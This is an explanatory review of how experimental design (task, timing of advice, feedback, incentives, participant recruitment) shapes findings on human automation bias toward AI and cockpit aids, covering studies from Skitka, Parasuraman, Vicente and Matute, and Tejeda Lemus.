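# How the design of human-AI experiments changes what they conclude about automation bias

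## Automation bias and the experiments that measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other evidence, and so to repeat the machine's errors. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on pilots who used automated cockpit aids. Researchers now study it in people who work with artificial intelligence, such as doctors who read scans with a classifier's help or students who ask a chatbot questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of it in several such settings, including medical diagnosis.

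Most of that evidence comes from experiments in which an AI system recommends an answer to a case and a participant makes the final decision. The experimenter knows the correct answer, so they can count how often participants follow the AI's incorrect recommendations. In many experiments participants do so often, while in others they catch most of the AI's errors. Researchers disagree about why the results differ.

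### The basic terms

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, as when a driver follows a satnav into a street that closed last week. Underreliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right, as when a driver ignores the satnav's warning of a traffic jam and gets stuck in it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called these failures misuse and disuse. An experiment needs to count both, because a participant who rejected every recommendation would never overrely on the AI but would still be a poor judge of it. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of catching AI errors must also measure whether people leave correct output alone.

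A second pair of terms describes what the person does with the machine's error. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's "correction" of a surname that was already right. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the writer sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" after the spell-checker fails to underline it. Research on cockpits and control rooms, where an alarm may fail to sound, has studied both. In most experiments on AI advice, the system offers an answer to every case, which leaves little room for omission errors, so nearly all the overreliance that researchers report is commission.

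Reliance is also different from trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling or an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may distrust a system and have to use it anyway. Someone else may express great trust in a system mainly because it tends to agree with them. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a count of decisions.

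### When following wrong advice is not a bias

Researchers can see overreliance in a single decision, but automation bias is a tendency they have to infer from many decisions. That inference is tricky because a sensible person who follows a good adviser will sometimes follow wrong advice.

The driver who followed the satnav into the closed street shows automation bias only if there was evidence against the machine, such as a "road closed" sign, and the driver gave it too little weight. If nothing at the corner showed that the street was closed, the driver did what almost anyone would do with a satnav that is usually right.

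*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that grading reliance by its outcome can penalize good decisions. If a person is right 60% of the time on a task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, a person who is unsure of the answer should follow the AI. On the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, outcome grading records overreliance, although the person chose the better strategy. Fok compares this to blaming a patient for seeing the best doctor in the world and having bad luck. Outcome grading can even give opposite marks to identical decisions. If two loan applicants have exactly the same file, the AI predicts that both will repay, and one defaults, then accepting the advice was "appropriate" for one applicant and "inappropriate" for the other. Fok proposes grading the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when the person follows the AI in cases where it can be expected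 to do better than the person would.

Outcome grading can also imply that the same person relied on the AI both too much and too little. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this contradiction in published experiments. Suppose the AI gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases wrong, and a participant follows it on 9 of those but rejects its advice on 7 cases where it was right. Most of the participant's 16 mistakes are overreliance. Yet following the AI every time would have produced only 10 mistakes, which suggests that the participant relied on it too little. Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information about the case and about each party's track record. They count overreliance only when people follow the AI more often than that decision-maker would.

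This stricter standard is hard to apply, and most experiments use something simpler. One common measure counts the cases in which wrong advice overturned a person's correct first judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, takes this measure from an earlier medical review. It comes closer to the idea of bias than a count of wrong answers does, since the person had already reached the correct answer alone. But it can still count a reasonable decision as bias. A pathologist who feels 60% sure of a correct diagnosis may reasonably switch to the answer of a system that is right nine times in ten, even if the system turns out to be wrong in that case.

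### One trial, step by step

Guo and colleagues describe an imaginary experiment that resembles many real ones. Two hundred people each read 20 profiles of criminal defendants and predict whether each defendant will be re-arrested. They go through the profiles alone first, then predict again with an AI's recommendation shown. Following one participant through one profile shows how many choices the experimenter has to make.

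Researchers make two of the choices, the task and whom to recruit, before the participant sees anything. In some tasks, participants can't prove the AI wrong. For example, even a careful reading of someone's profile can't establish for certain whether they will be re-arrested. Other tasks allow a check. In Fok's example, the AI claims that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, which anyone can trace. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people's reliance matched the quality of the advice. Twenty of them used lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online, and the average experiment had about 309 participants. Half of the 22 papers listed recruiting lay people for tasks outside their expertise as a limitation.

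Participants see the profile and, at some point, the AI's recommendation. The experimenter sets the AI's accuracy, which determines how much evidence about overreliance the experiment can yield. An AI that is right on 90% of 20 profiles gives each participant only two chances to overrely. Lowering its accuracy to 60% gives eight chances, but it also gives participants a good reason to ignore the advice, so the experiment no longer measures quite the same thing. In 7 of the 22 experiments, the researchers simulated the AI. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, see a drawback in simulations with preset accuracy, which leave out the fact that real AI systems' judgements correlate to some degree with people's. A simulated AI may therefore make errors on cases that people find easy, where those errors are simple to catch.

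The timing of the advice is a further choice, and two arrangements dominate.

With concurrent advice, the recommendation is on screen from the moment the task appears. This resembles many workplaces, where asking for an unaided answer first would take extra time. However, researchers can't tell from agreement alone whether a participant adopted the AI's answer or reached it independently.

In a judge-advisor design, the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. The researcher can observe whether the participant switched. If the answers are numbers, the researcher can also calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the participant moved towards the advice divided by the initial gap between their estimate and the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer already agrees with the advice.

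Raees and Papangelis found the two-step arrangement in 20 of their 22 experiments and concurrent advice in 4, with some papers using both. The two-step arrangement suits measurement, but answering first may also change how participants respond to the advice. Having to commit to an answer before the advice arrives is a form of cognitive forcing, which means design features that make people think for themselves before they accept a recommendation. Researchers are therefore measuring overreliance with an arrangement that designers also use to reduce it. Steyvers and Kumar describe two other arrangements, in which the advice appears after a delay or only when the participant asks for it.

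Next the participant decides, and the experimenter may add a confidence prompt, which asks how sure they are. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, an experiment with ChatGPT, asked for this rating before and after the advice, so it could track how the advice changed people's certainty as well as their answers. The prompt itself may influence the decision, because someone who has to say how sure they are may stop and reconsider the case. Psychologists call a change in behaviour caused by measurement "reactivity".

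After the participant decides, the experimenter either reveals whether the defendant was re-arrested or moves to the next profile. Revealing the correct answer at this point is called outcome feedback, and it lets participants learn over time when the AI fails. Without it, they have to judge the AI from the instructions and from the cases where its advice looked plainly odd.

The last choice, how participants are paid, affects the whole session. A flat fee rewards finishing quickly, and agreeing with the AI is usually the quickest way to finish. A bonus for each correct answer gives participants a reason to check the AI's answers, if they can check them and the bonus is worth the effort.

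After the session, the researcher can also compare overall accuracy. Synergy means that a person with AI does better than either one alone. Steyvers and Kumar, who call it complementarity, observe that many experiments have shown only that people with an AI do better than people without one. That is easy to achieve when the AI is more accurate than the person, who could do it by accepting every recommendation.

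### Where overreliance comes from

Researchers agree that people sometimes follow advice they could have recognized as wrong. They disagree about whether people already have this tendency when they enter the laboratory or whether certain experimental designs produce it.

Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, connect automation bias to two general features of human judgement. People tend to avoid mental effort, and accepting a recommendation takes less effort than checking it. They may also overestimate a machine's accuracy. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call the first kind of explanation a "cognitive heuristic account" and the second an "overtrust account". On either account, the cause lies mainly in the person, and overreliance should appear in varying amounts across many tasks and kinds of participant.

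Some of the automation bias found in experiments may reflect who took part and what they were asked to do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias had used experts on tasks that fitted their own work. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies could come from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. However, the comparison covers only thirteen studies, and expertise, task and motivation all change together, so it cannot show which of them matters. Professional expertise is also not always necessary to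 avoid the bias. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) reported no automation bias among crowd workers and attributed this to the task and the design of the experiment.

Some results fit both views. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, which the experimenter controls, and when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI, which they brought with them. Both sides could accept Bengio and colleagues' conclusion that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. The views lead to different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes one design choice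 and holds the others fixed. If the tendency is general, feedback or a bonus should reduce overreliance but leave much of it in place, whereas if the design is responsible, the right choices should remove most of it.

Whether automation bias is general or comes mostly from the design of the task matters for human oversight of AI, because many plans for using AI safely give a person the last word. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) calls overriding wrong recommendations a central promise of keeping a human in the loop, but adds that in practice people often cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. Romeo and Conti note that Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and AI Act stress human oversight without adequately addressing automation bias. If the bias is general, a hospital or a bank has to assume that some of the AI's errors will get past its reviewers however it arranges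 their work, so it needs other safeguards. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests its staff for overreliance, as one way to monitor the problem. If the design produces most of the bias, the same reviewers might do much better with a different interface or prompt feedback on their mistakes. But then an experiment that finds little bias is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who learn the right answer seconds after each decision may catch errors that a loan officer, who waits years to find out whether a borrower repays, would miss.

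## The view that automation bias is a general human tendency

The argument that automation bias is a general tendency starts from ordinary limits on attention. People can watch only a few things at once, and checking a machine takes effort they could spend elsewhere. When the machine is usually right, most checks find nothing wrong. Someone who checks an alarm panel a hundred times and finds it correct every time has good reason to check less often, so they will probably be looking at something else when it does fail.

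On this view, people can show automation bias simply because they ration their attention, as everyone does, even if they are not lazy and don't believe that computers are infallible. Romeo and Conti, drawing on an earlier review, note that engineers who make a system more accurate can also make the bias more likely, because people often stop evaluating the output of a system they see as highly reliable.

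Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey set out this view in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They connect automation bias with automation complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little, and argue that both depend on how people direct their attention. They report that both occur in novices and experts. They conclude that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

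### Monitoring a steady machine

This view rests partly on an earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a manual tracking task, managed the fuel, and monitored an automated routine that detected system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves. Each one they missed was an omission error.

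The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than the others.

This fits the attention account well. People have a reason to keep checking a machine whose performance keeps changing, but they can settle into a habit with a steady one. The effect also took time to appear. If participants had arrived with blind faith in automation, they should have missed failures from the start, so it seems more likely that they learned to look less.

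Parasuraman and colleagues then removed the other two tasks. When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable. Complacency had appeared only when people were busy, so the findings support the narrower claim that busy people miss failures, not that people do so in general. Someone who holds the general view can reply that being busy is normal, since organisations often install automation so that operators can do other things.

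### The same events with and without an aid

People also miss things when no machine is helping them, so to show that the machine is responsible, researchers need to know how many of the same events people would have missed without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) made this comparison in a simulated flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

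Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but the gauges and map were always accurate.

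The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It failed to announce six, each an opportunity for an omission error. For another six, it gave a direction that the gauges or map contradicted, each an opportunity for a commission error.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
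| Wrong directions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Participants with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for participants without it. The aided group also followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong directions. This is better evidence of bias than a simple count of wrong answers, because the correct answer was on the screen and participants knew that the gauges and map were always right. The only defence of their behaviour is that looking away from the joystick task hurt their performance on it.

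Yet the same participants scored higher overall. By subtraction, the aid added about 11 correct responses on the events it handled correctly and removed about 6 on the other 12. The net gain depends on how often the experimenters made the aid fail. If people had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the advantage would have disappeared once the aid failed on about a fifth of the events.

The message therefore depends on which number a writer reports. The abstract of Skitka and colleagues' paper states that people without the aid outperformed people who had it, which is true of the events the aid got wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated this gap as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design. Neither message conveys that, over the whole session, students did better with the aid than without it.

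Some details also complicate the usual explanations. Participants underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They also did not seem to use the attention they saved on the gauges for something else, because their tracking was no better than the other group's and they found the session just as difficult. Participants who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more errors. They may have treated those jobs as the aid's, despite the instructions.

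### Attempts to remove the bias

Skitka tried several simple remedies in a second experiment, in which 144 students did a similar task alone or in pairs. The experimenters told some participants that they could check the aid's directions and others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every direction.

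Having a second crew member, the on-screen reminder or the order to verify made no difference to either kind of error. On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong directions. Teaching people about the errors did not reduce omission errors, but that group followed only 2.59 wrong directions, compared with 3.84 for people given the usual instructions. This reduction seems to conflict with the claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Both can be true if "prevent" means "eliminate", because the trained group still followed 43% of the wrong directions.

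Professional pilots also showed automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of modern "glass cockpit" aircraft fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a post hoc analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they also tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had never appeared.

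In one of Skitka's other studies, the average bias did disappear. Seventy students imagined flying a plane, hearing a loud bang and smelling smoke. The flight computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. In 18 versions of the story, the experimenters stated how often each source was correct, such as 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges, and asked which engine to turn off. Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Most participants followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference.

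Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to look at the other evidence. If they looked at it and then discounted it in favour of the computer, they should also have done so in the written story, which removed the need to search for evidence, along with the time pressure and the other tasks. This reasoning supports the attention account, but it also limits the bias to situations where people have to find the evidence for themselves.

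### What a 26% higher risk means

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 papers, selected from 13,821, from fields such as healthcare and aviation. A meta-analysis in their review found that wrong advice from clinical decision support systems, software that helps clinicians with decisions such as diagnosis, increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

The risk ratio of 1.26 means that clinicians were 1.26 times as likely to make a wrong decision with wrong advice as without it. It does not mean that they followed 26% of the wrong advice, or that their error rate rose by 26 percentage points. If clinicians working alone would get 20% of cases wrong, the ratio implies that they would get about 25% wrong with wrong advice, or five extra errors per 100 cases. If they would get 50% wrong alone, it implies 63%, or 13 extra errors.

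A ratio like this depends heavily on how well people do without help. In Skitka's first experiment, the average number of missed events rose from 0.18 to 2.44, a ratio of more than 13. The students hardly ever missed those events alone, so almost any number of errors with the aid would have produced a large ratio, and they were not necessarily ten times as biased as the clinicians. On a task where people alone get half the cases wrong, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if they follow every piece of wrong advice. Percentage points are easier to compare across experiments, and on that scale the students' omission errors rose by 38 points.

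The 26% is also specific to clinical software and is not an average over all 74 papers. Goddard and colleagues found that workload, time pressure and task complexity affected the bias, as did people's trust, confidence and experience, so they did not describe a fixed tendency. The possible remedies they listed included training, emphasising accountability, changing where advice appears on the screen, and giving people information instead of a recommendation. They also noted that most research found that clinicians performed better overall with these systems.

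### Evidence from AI systems

The early experiments used fairly simple cockpit aids, and people might respond differently to an AI that offers a diagnosis. Romeo and Conti's review covers research on AI published between 2015 and April 2025. It confirms some older findings about trust and attention and adds other influences, including how much people know about AI, their professional expertise and how hard the advice is to check. Explanations of the AI's reasoning do not reliably help. Those that are too technical or too simple may increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals.

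Romeo and Conti also respond to Parasuraman and colleagues' finding that complacency disappeared when people had only one task. They cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, who found automation bias in single tasks too and linked it more closely to mental load than to the number of tasks. Checking one difficult recommendation can be demanding enough to produce the bias.

Romeo and Conti's review of 35 studies shows that automation bias has appeared in many settings, but not how common it is or how often researchers have looked for it and failed to find it. Romeo and Conti searched for papers that used terms such as "automation bias", "over-reliance" and "cognitive bias", and they excluded preprints and conference proceedings. Researchers whose participants handled AI advice well may have had no reason to use those terms, so the search may have missed their papers.

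Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated since their previous report, in January 2025. But they limit the claim to "some contexts", and one of their examples fits the term only loosely. In that experiment, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards the ones it suggested. This shows that the chatbot influenced them, but opinions can't be marked correct or incorrect, so it is hard to say that they repeated its errors.

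The psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested this more directly by including a group with no AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), they ran three experiments on a fictitious disease. Participants saw images of tissue with dark and light cells and decided whether the patient was ill according to which colour was in the majority. They had to show in a practice round that they could do this. A simulated AI then displayed its answer above each of 60 images. It was wrong on ten, all with the same 60–40 mix of colours. The experimenters kept these out of the first ten images so that the AI would not make a bad first impression.

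The third experiment had 243 participants in three groups. One group worked with the AI, one worked with it after reading a warning that such systems can be biased and make mistakes, and one read the warning but worked alone. On the images that the AI got wrong, people working alone made errors 4% of the time, compared with 35% for unwarned participants with the AI and 32% for warned ones. The difference between the two groups with the AI was not statistically significant.

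People working alone got about 3% of all 60 images wrong, while the AI got 17% wrong, so these errors can't be justified as deference to a better adviser. People who had the AI's help got about 6% wrong. The AI therefore made people worse overall on this task, whereas Skitka's aid had raised the total score. More than 80% of those who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%.

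Warnings seemed to reduce errors more in the other two experiments. In the first, participants who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the critical images, compared with 29% for participants who read nothing about its accuracy. Participants who read the same information stated as 80% correct made errors on 20%. In the second, a general warning also reduced errors. But the third experiment was a preregistered replication of the second, and the same warning did not significantly reduce errors while the AI was on, so the benefit is uncertain.

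The warning may still have had some effect after the experimenters switched the AI off. When participants then classified more images alone, those who had used the AI without a warning got 24% of the critical kind wrong, significantly more than the 6% for people who had never used it. Warned participants got 15% wrong, which did not differ significantly from either group. This is only weak evidence that warnings stop people from learning an AI's mistakes.

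### What "general" can mean

The view that automation bias is a general tendency has to allow for exceptions, because the founding experiments found situations in which people did not overrely on machines. Participants caught the automation's failures when they had nothing else to do, and they gave a computer and gauges equal weight when a written story described both.

Calling the tendency general also cannot mean that everyone has it to a similar degree. In Skitka's first experiment, 23% of the aided students followed all six wrong directions, while about a quarter followed two or fewer. In the story about the engines, the average was close to zero, but people fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. Errors with the AI in Vicente and Matute's third experiment also varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation larger than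 the average.

A weaker claim is that wrong advice from a machine leads to more errors than no advice, averaged over many tasks and people. The evidence supports this well, but it is also compatible with the view that experimental design explains the bias. The average increase in errors would be above zero even if some designs produced a lot of bias and others produced none.

It is more useful to think of the tendency as a disposition, in the sense that glass is fragile even when nobody drops it. People tend to stop checking a machine when it is usually right, checking takes effort, and other work needs their attention. Those conditions are common in cockpits and hospitals, so the tendency could still cause errors in many workplaces. On this view, automation bias should vary with the task, the interface and accountability. But if every experiment without bias counts as one in which the right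 conditions were missing, no result could count against the view. Its supporters need to say beforehand which conditions matter.

In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, participants had a single, fairly easy task, and the image was on the screen directly below the AI's answer. They repeated about a third of the AI's errors, although earlier results on single tasks and visible evidence suggested they should catch nearly all of them. Even the small effort of judging a 60–40 image may have been enough to make accepting the AI's answer tempting, which would fit the idea that people avoid checks that take effort. Or participants may have looked properly and then doubted what they saw, which limited attention cannot explain. Either way, the bias appeared under easier conditions than the founding experiments would suggest. But the participants were lay people who earned a flat £1.30 for about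 13 minutes' work, and the only feedback Vicente and Matute describe came in the practice round. If participants had been given a bonus for accuracy, or feedback throughout, they might have trusted their own judgment more.

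## The view that automation bias depends on the experiment

Researchers who doubt that automation bias is a general tendency think most people can use an AI's advice sensibly if the experiment allows it. A participant who doesn't know the task, never learns the right answer and is paid the same for any answer has little chance of catching the AI's errors and little reason to try.

In a 2022 study by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, participants saw an AI's answer for three-quarters of the images they classified. They often overrode its mistakes, even though agreeing with it would have been the easiest way to finish.

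### Sorting noisy images

The 132 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, like those in several of the experiments that did find automation bias. Each participant sorted 256 photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle, clock and oven. The researchers had distorted the photographs with phase noise, which breaks up the shapes in an image by shifting the wave patterns that make it up. The noise had eight levels, ranging from one that left the photograph unchanged to one that made it almost unrecognisable.

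In each of four rounds, participants classified 48 images with an AI's help and then 16 without it. Everyone saw the same 256 images in a random order, so the same image came with advice for some people and without it for others. This let the researchers compare how people classified the same image with and without help.

The advice came from a real image classifier, so the researchers did not plant its mistakes. They trained three versions for different lengths of time. Classifier A was less accurate than people, B was about as accurate, and C was more accurate. Each participant worked with only one classifier, and each classifier was assigned 44 participants.

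The advice was concurrent, shown beside the image as a grid of the 16 categories in shades of green. Darker shades marked categories to which the classifier assigned a higher probability. A single dark square meant high confidence, while several pale ones meant low confidence.

Participants chose a category and submitted it by pressing one of three buttons, for low, medium or high confidence. The correct category then lit up in blue, and a wrong choice turned red. The AI's shading stayed on screen, so participants could see after every image whether they had been right and whether the AI had.

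### How well people used the advice

People were more accurate with the AI than without it, whichever classifier they had. *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper from the same laboratory, reports average accuracy for 60 people who did this task under the same arrangement. They classified 57% of images correctly with help from classifier A, 62% with B and 68% with C.

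The improvement with classifier A is the most informative result. A was less accurate than people, so anyone who always followed it would have done worse than they did alone. Participants must have taken its advice selectively, on images where it was likely to help. This result is an example of synergy, because participants did better with the classifier than either did alone.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues tested for automation bias by comparing participants with a hypothetical person who always chooses the AI's top category and is therefore exactly as accurate as the AI. Participants were clearly more accurate than this person with classifier A, but they came much closer with B and C, where Tejeda Lemus and colleagues describe only "subtle differences". The evidence against bias is therefore weaker for the two better classifiers. Always following the AI is also an extreme standard, since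 a person could often overrely on the AI without following it every time.

The researchers also calculated a ceiling on performance by counting an image as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right. If a person working alone gets 50 of 100 images right, and the AI gets 20 of the other 50 right, the ceiling is 70. A person could reach it reliably only by knowing who was right every time they and the AI disagreed. Participants still came close to it with all three classifiers.

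The gap between participants and the always-follow strategy was widest on images where participants had low confidence. The classifiers also did badly on those images, so copying them would have led to many errors. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues present these comparisons as graphs without significance tests, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

In the companion paper, Tejeda and colleagues looked more closely at when people took the advice. They used the images that participants classified alone to estimate each person's ability and each image's difficulty. From these estimates they predicted what participants would have answered without the AI, and inferred how often participants had switched to its answer. People took advice most often when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and they took more of it from the better AI classifiers.

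Tejeda and colleagues then compared the average participant's strategy with randomly generated ones. The average strategy was more accurate than 97% of them for classifier A, 87% for B and 92% for C. This is a fairly lenient test, because many random strategies are foolish, such as ignoring the AI when it is confident and you are not. Despite the good average, a few participants used poor strategies.

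### Three possible causes

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found no automation bias when many others had. Any of these could be true without the others.

One reason is that participants were used to recognising everyday objects, so they were good at the task and knew when they couldn't make out an image. This could reconcile the result with the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies*, in which all four studies without automation bias had used experts, since crowd workers with no expertise in medicine or criminal justice are still experts at recognising cats and clocks. However, Tejeda and colleagues found that accuracy on the noisiest images fell close to one in 16, the rate expected from guessing. Skill can't have protected participants from automation bias on those images, so if familiarity helped, it must have done so by letting them know that they were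 guessing.

Another possible explanation is the confidence prompt, which may have made people think about how strong their evidence was. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues concede that the prompt is not an obvious form of cognitive forcing. The AI's advice was on screen all along, and participants rated their confidence as they submitted their answer, so the prompt did not make them form their own view first. The companion paper gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Its participants also rated their confidence, but the paper mentions only familiarity and feedback as reasons they used the advice so well.

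The last is outcome feedback. Tejeda and colleagues didn't tell participants how accurate the classifier was, but showed them the correct answer after every image. Participants could therefore learn how often the AI was right and whether to trust its dark green squares more than its pale ones. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues believe that people learned more than the AI's average accuracy. People with classifier A improved, even though someone who knew only that it was less accurate than they were would have had no reason to use it.

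Tejeda Lemus and colleagues name low stakes as a key limitation of their study. Mistaking a bear for a dog in an online experiment has no serious consequences, so people might treat advice differently when an error could harm a patient.

### Why the experiment cannot identify the cause

All the participants did a familiar task, rated their confidence and received feedback. To learn whether feedback mattered, the researchers would have needed a group that received none but did everything else the same. Without that group, we can't tell how much of the result, if any, came from feedback. Two of these features may also help only in combination.

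The researchers varied the noise in the images, which changed how well people could do the task, but this does not test familiarity. A person who can't make out an image should rely more on a confident AI. If people followed the AI more on noisier images, that could be good judgement.

The cause could also be something Tejeda Lemus and colleagues did not list. For example, participants classified 16 images alone after every 48 they classified with the AI's help, which kept them in practice and reminded them how well they could do without it. The shading may also have mattered, because it showed people when the AI was unsure.

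The same researchers later tested the effect of the shading in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023). They had 135 people classify noisy images alone and then again with an AI's advice. About half saw the AI's confidence in each category, while the others saw only its top choice. With the most accurate classifier, showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%. With the least accurate, which had no training on noisy images, showing confidence lowered those odds by 23% and raised by 56% the odds that people would change their first answer. The researchers suspect that this classifier's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

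Everyone in the 2023 experiment had the three features that were supposed to explain the good result in 2022: familiarity, a confidence prompt and feedback. They still improved on their first answers on average, but those with the worst classifier made more mistakes when they could see its confidence, so the three features together did not stop a misleading display from doing harm.

Another problem with the 2022 experiment is how it selected participants. To take part, people had to classify four out of five noisy images correctly without the AI, and they could take this quiz twice. If the attempts were independent, someone clicking at random among 16 categories would have had about one chance in 7,000 of passing. Someone who could classify 60% of such images would have passed a little over half the time, and someone who could classify 90% would almost always have passed. The researchers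 wanted to exclude people who were clicking at random, but the quiz would also have excluded some who were weak at the task or paying little attention, and they might have been the most likely to copy the AI. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues do not report how many people failed.

However, screening alone probably doesn't explain the result. Vicente and Matute's participants also had to pass a practice round, but many still followed the AI's errors on an easy task, so being able to do a task evidently isn't enough to prevent automation bias. Feedback seems a better explanation, because Vicente and Matute describe giving it only in the practice round. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, so comparing them can only suggest a cause.

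### How supporters of the general view can respond

Someone who thinks automation bias is general can reply that the participants' only task was classifying images, and that Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency only in people with several tasks. This reply is incomplete because Vicente and Matute's participants also had only one task.

The AI's error rate is a better defense of the general view. People may stop checking a machine that is usually right, but these classifiers were often wrong. In the companion paper, people using classifier C were 68% accurate, about the same as the classifier itself, so even the best AI must have been wrong on roughly a third of the images, about twice as often as Vicente and Matute's. Participants in the noisy-image experiment saw the AI make a mistake every few images, with the correct answer in blue beside it, so they had little opportunity to become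 complacent. The result might have been different with an AI that was right 98% of the time.

If a light workload and an unreliable AI explain why people did so well, then the other side is right that an experimenter can largely remove automation bias by choosing the right conditions. A supporter of the general view can still argue that feedback and confidence prompts would not remove the bias when people are busy and the AI is nearly always right, since the noisy-image experiment didn't test those conditions.

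### Explaining the experiments that did find bias

One experiment in which people show no automation bias is enough to refute the claim that people always overrely on an AI when they see its advice, but it doesn't explain why so many other experiments found overreliance.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers often blame people for poor decisions without giving them enough information to make good ones. They examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of these, people made decisions under uncertainty, which the researchers could score, and all 39 papers drew conclusions about flaws in those decisions, such as overreliance. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, and three of those did so only in some of the conditions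 they compared.

Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people use an AI's predictions of delays to decide which flights to book. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate but not how often flights are late. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, its predictions of a delay will be correct 80% of the time. If only 10% are late, it will correctly flag 8 flights in every 100 and wrongly flag 18, so its predictions of a delay will be correct only 31% of the time. Trusting a predicted delay would be sensible in the first case but mistaken in the second, and participants can't tell which case they are in.

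This criticism shows that the researchers couldn't tell bias from a reasonable guess about missing information, not that people in those experiments were free of bias. It also doesn't apply to every experiment. The participants studied by Skitka and by Vicente and Matute had the information they needed on the screen, and many followed the machine anyway. A defender of the design view has to explain those results differently, for example by the effort of looking or the lack of a reward for accuracy.

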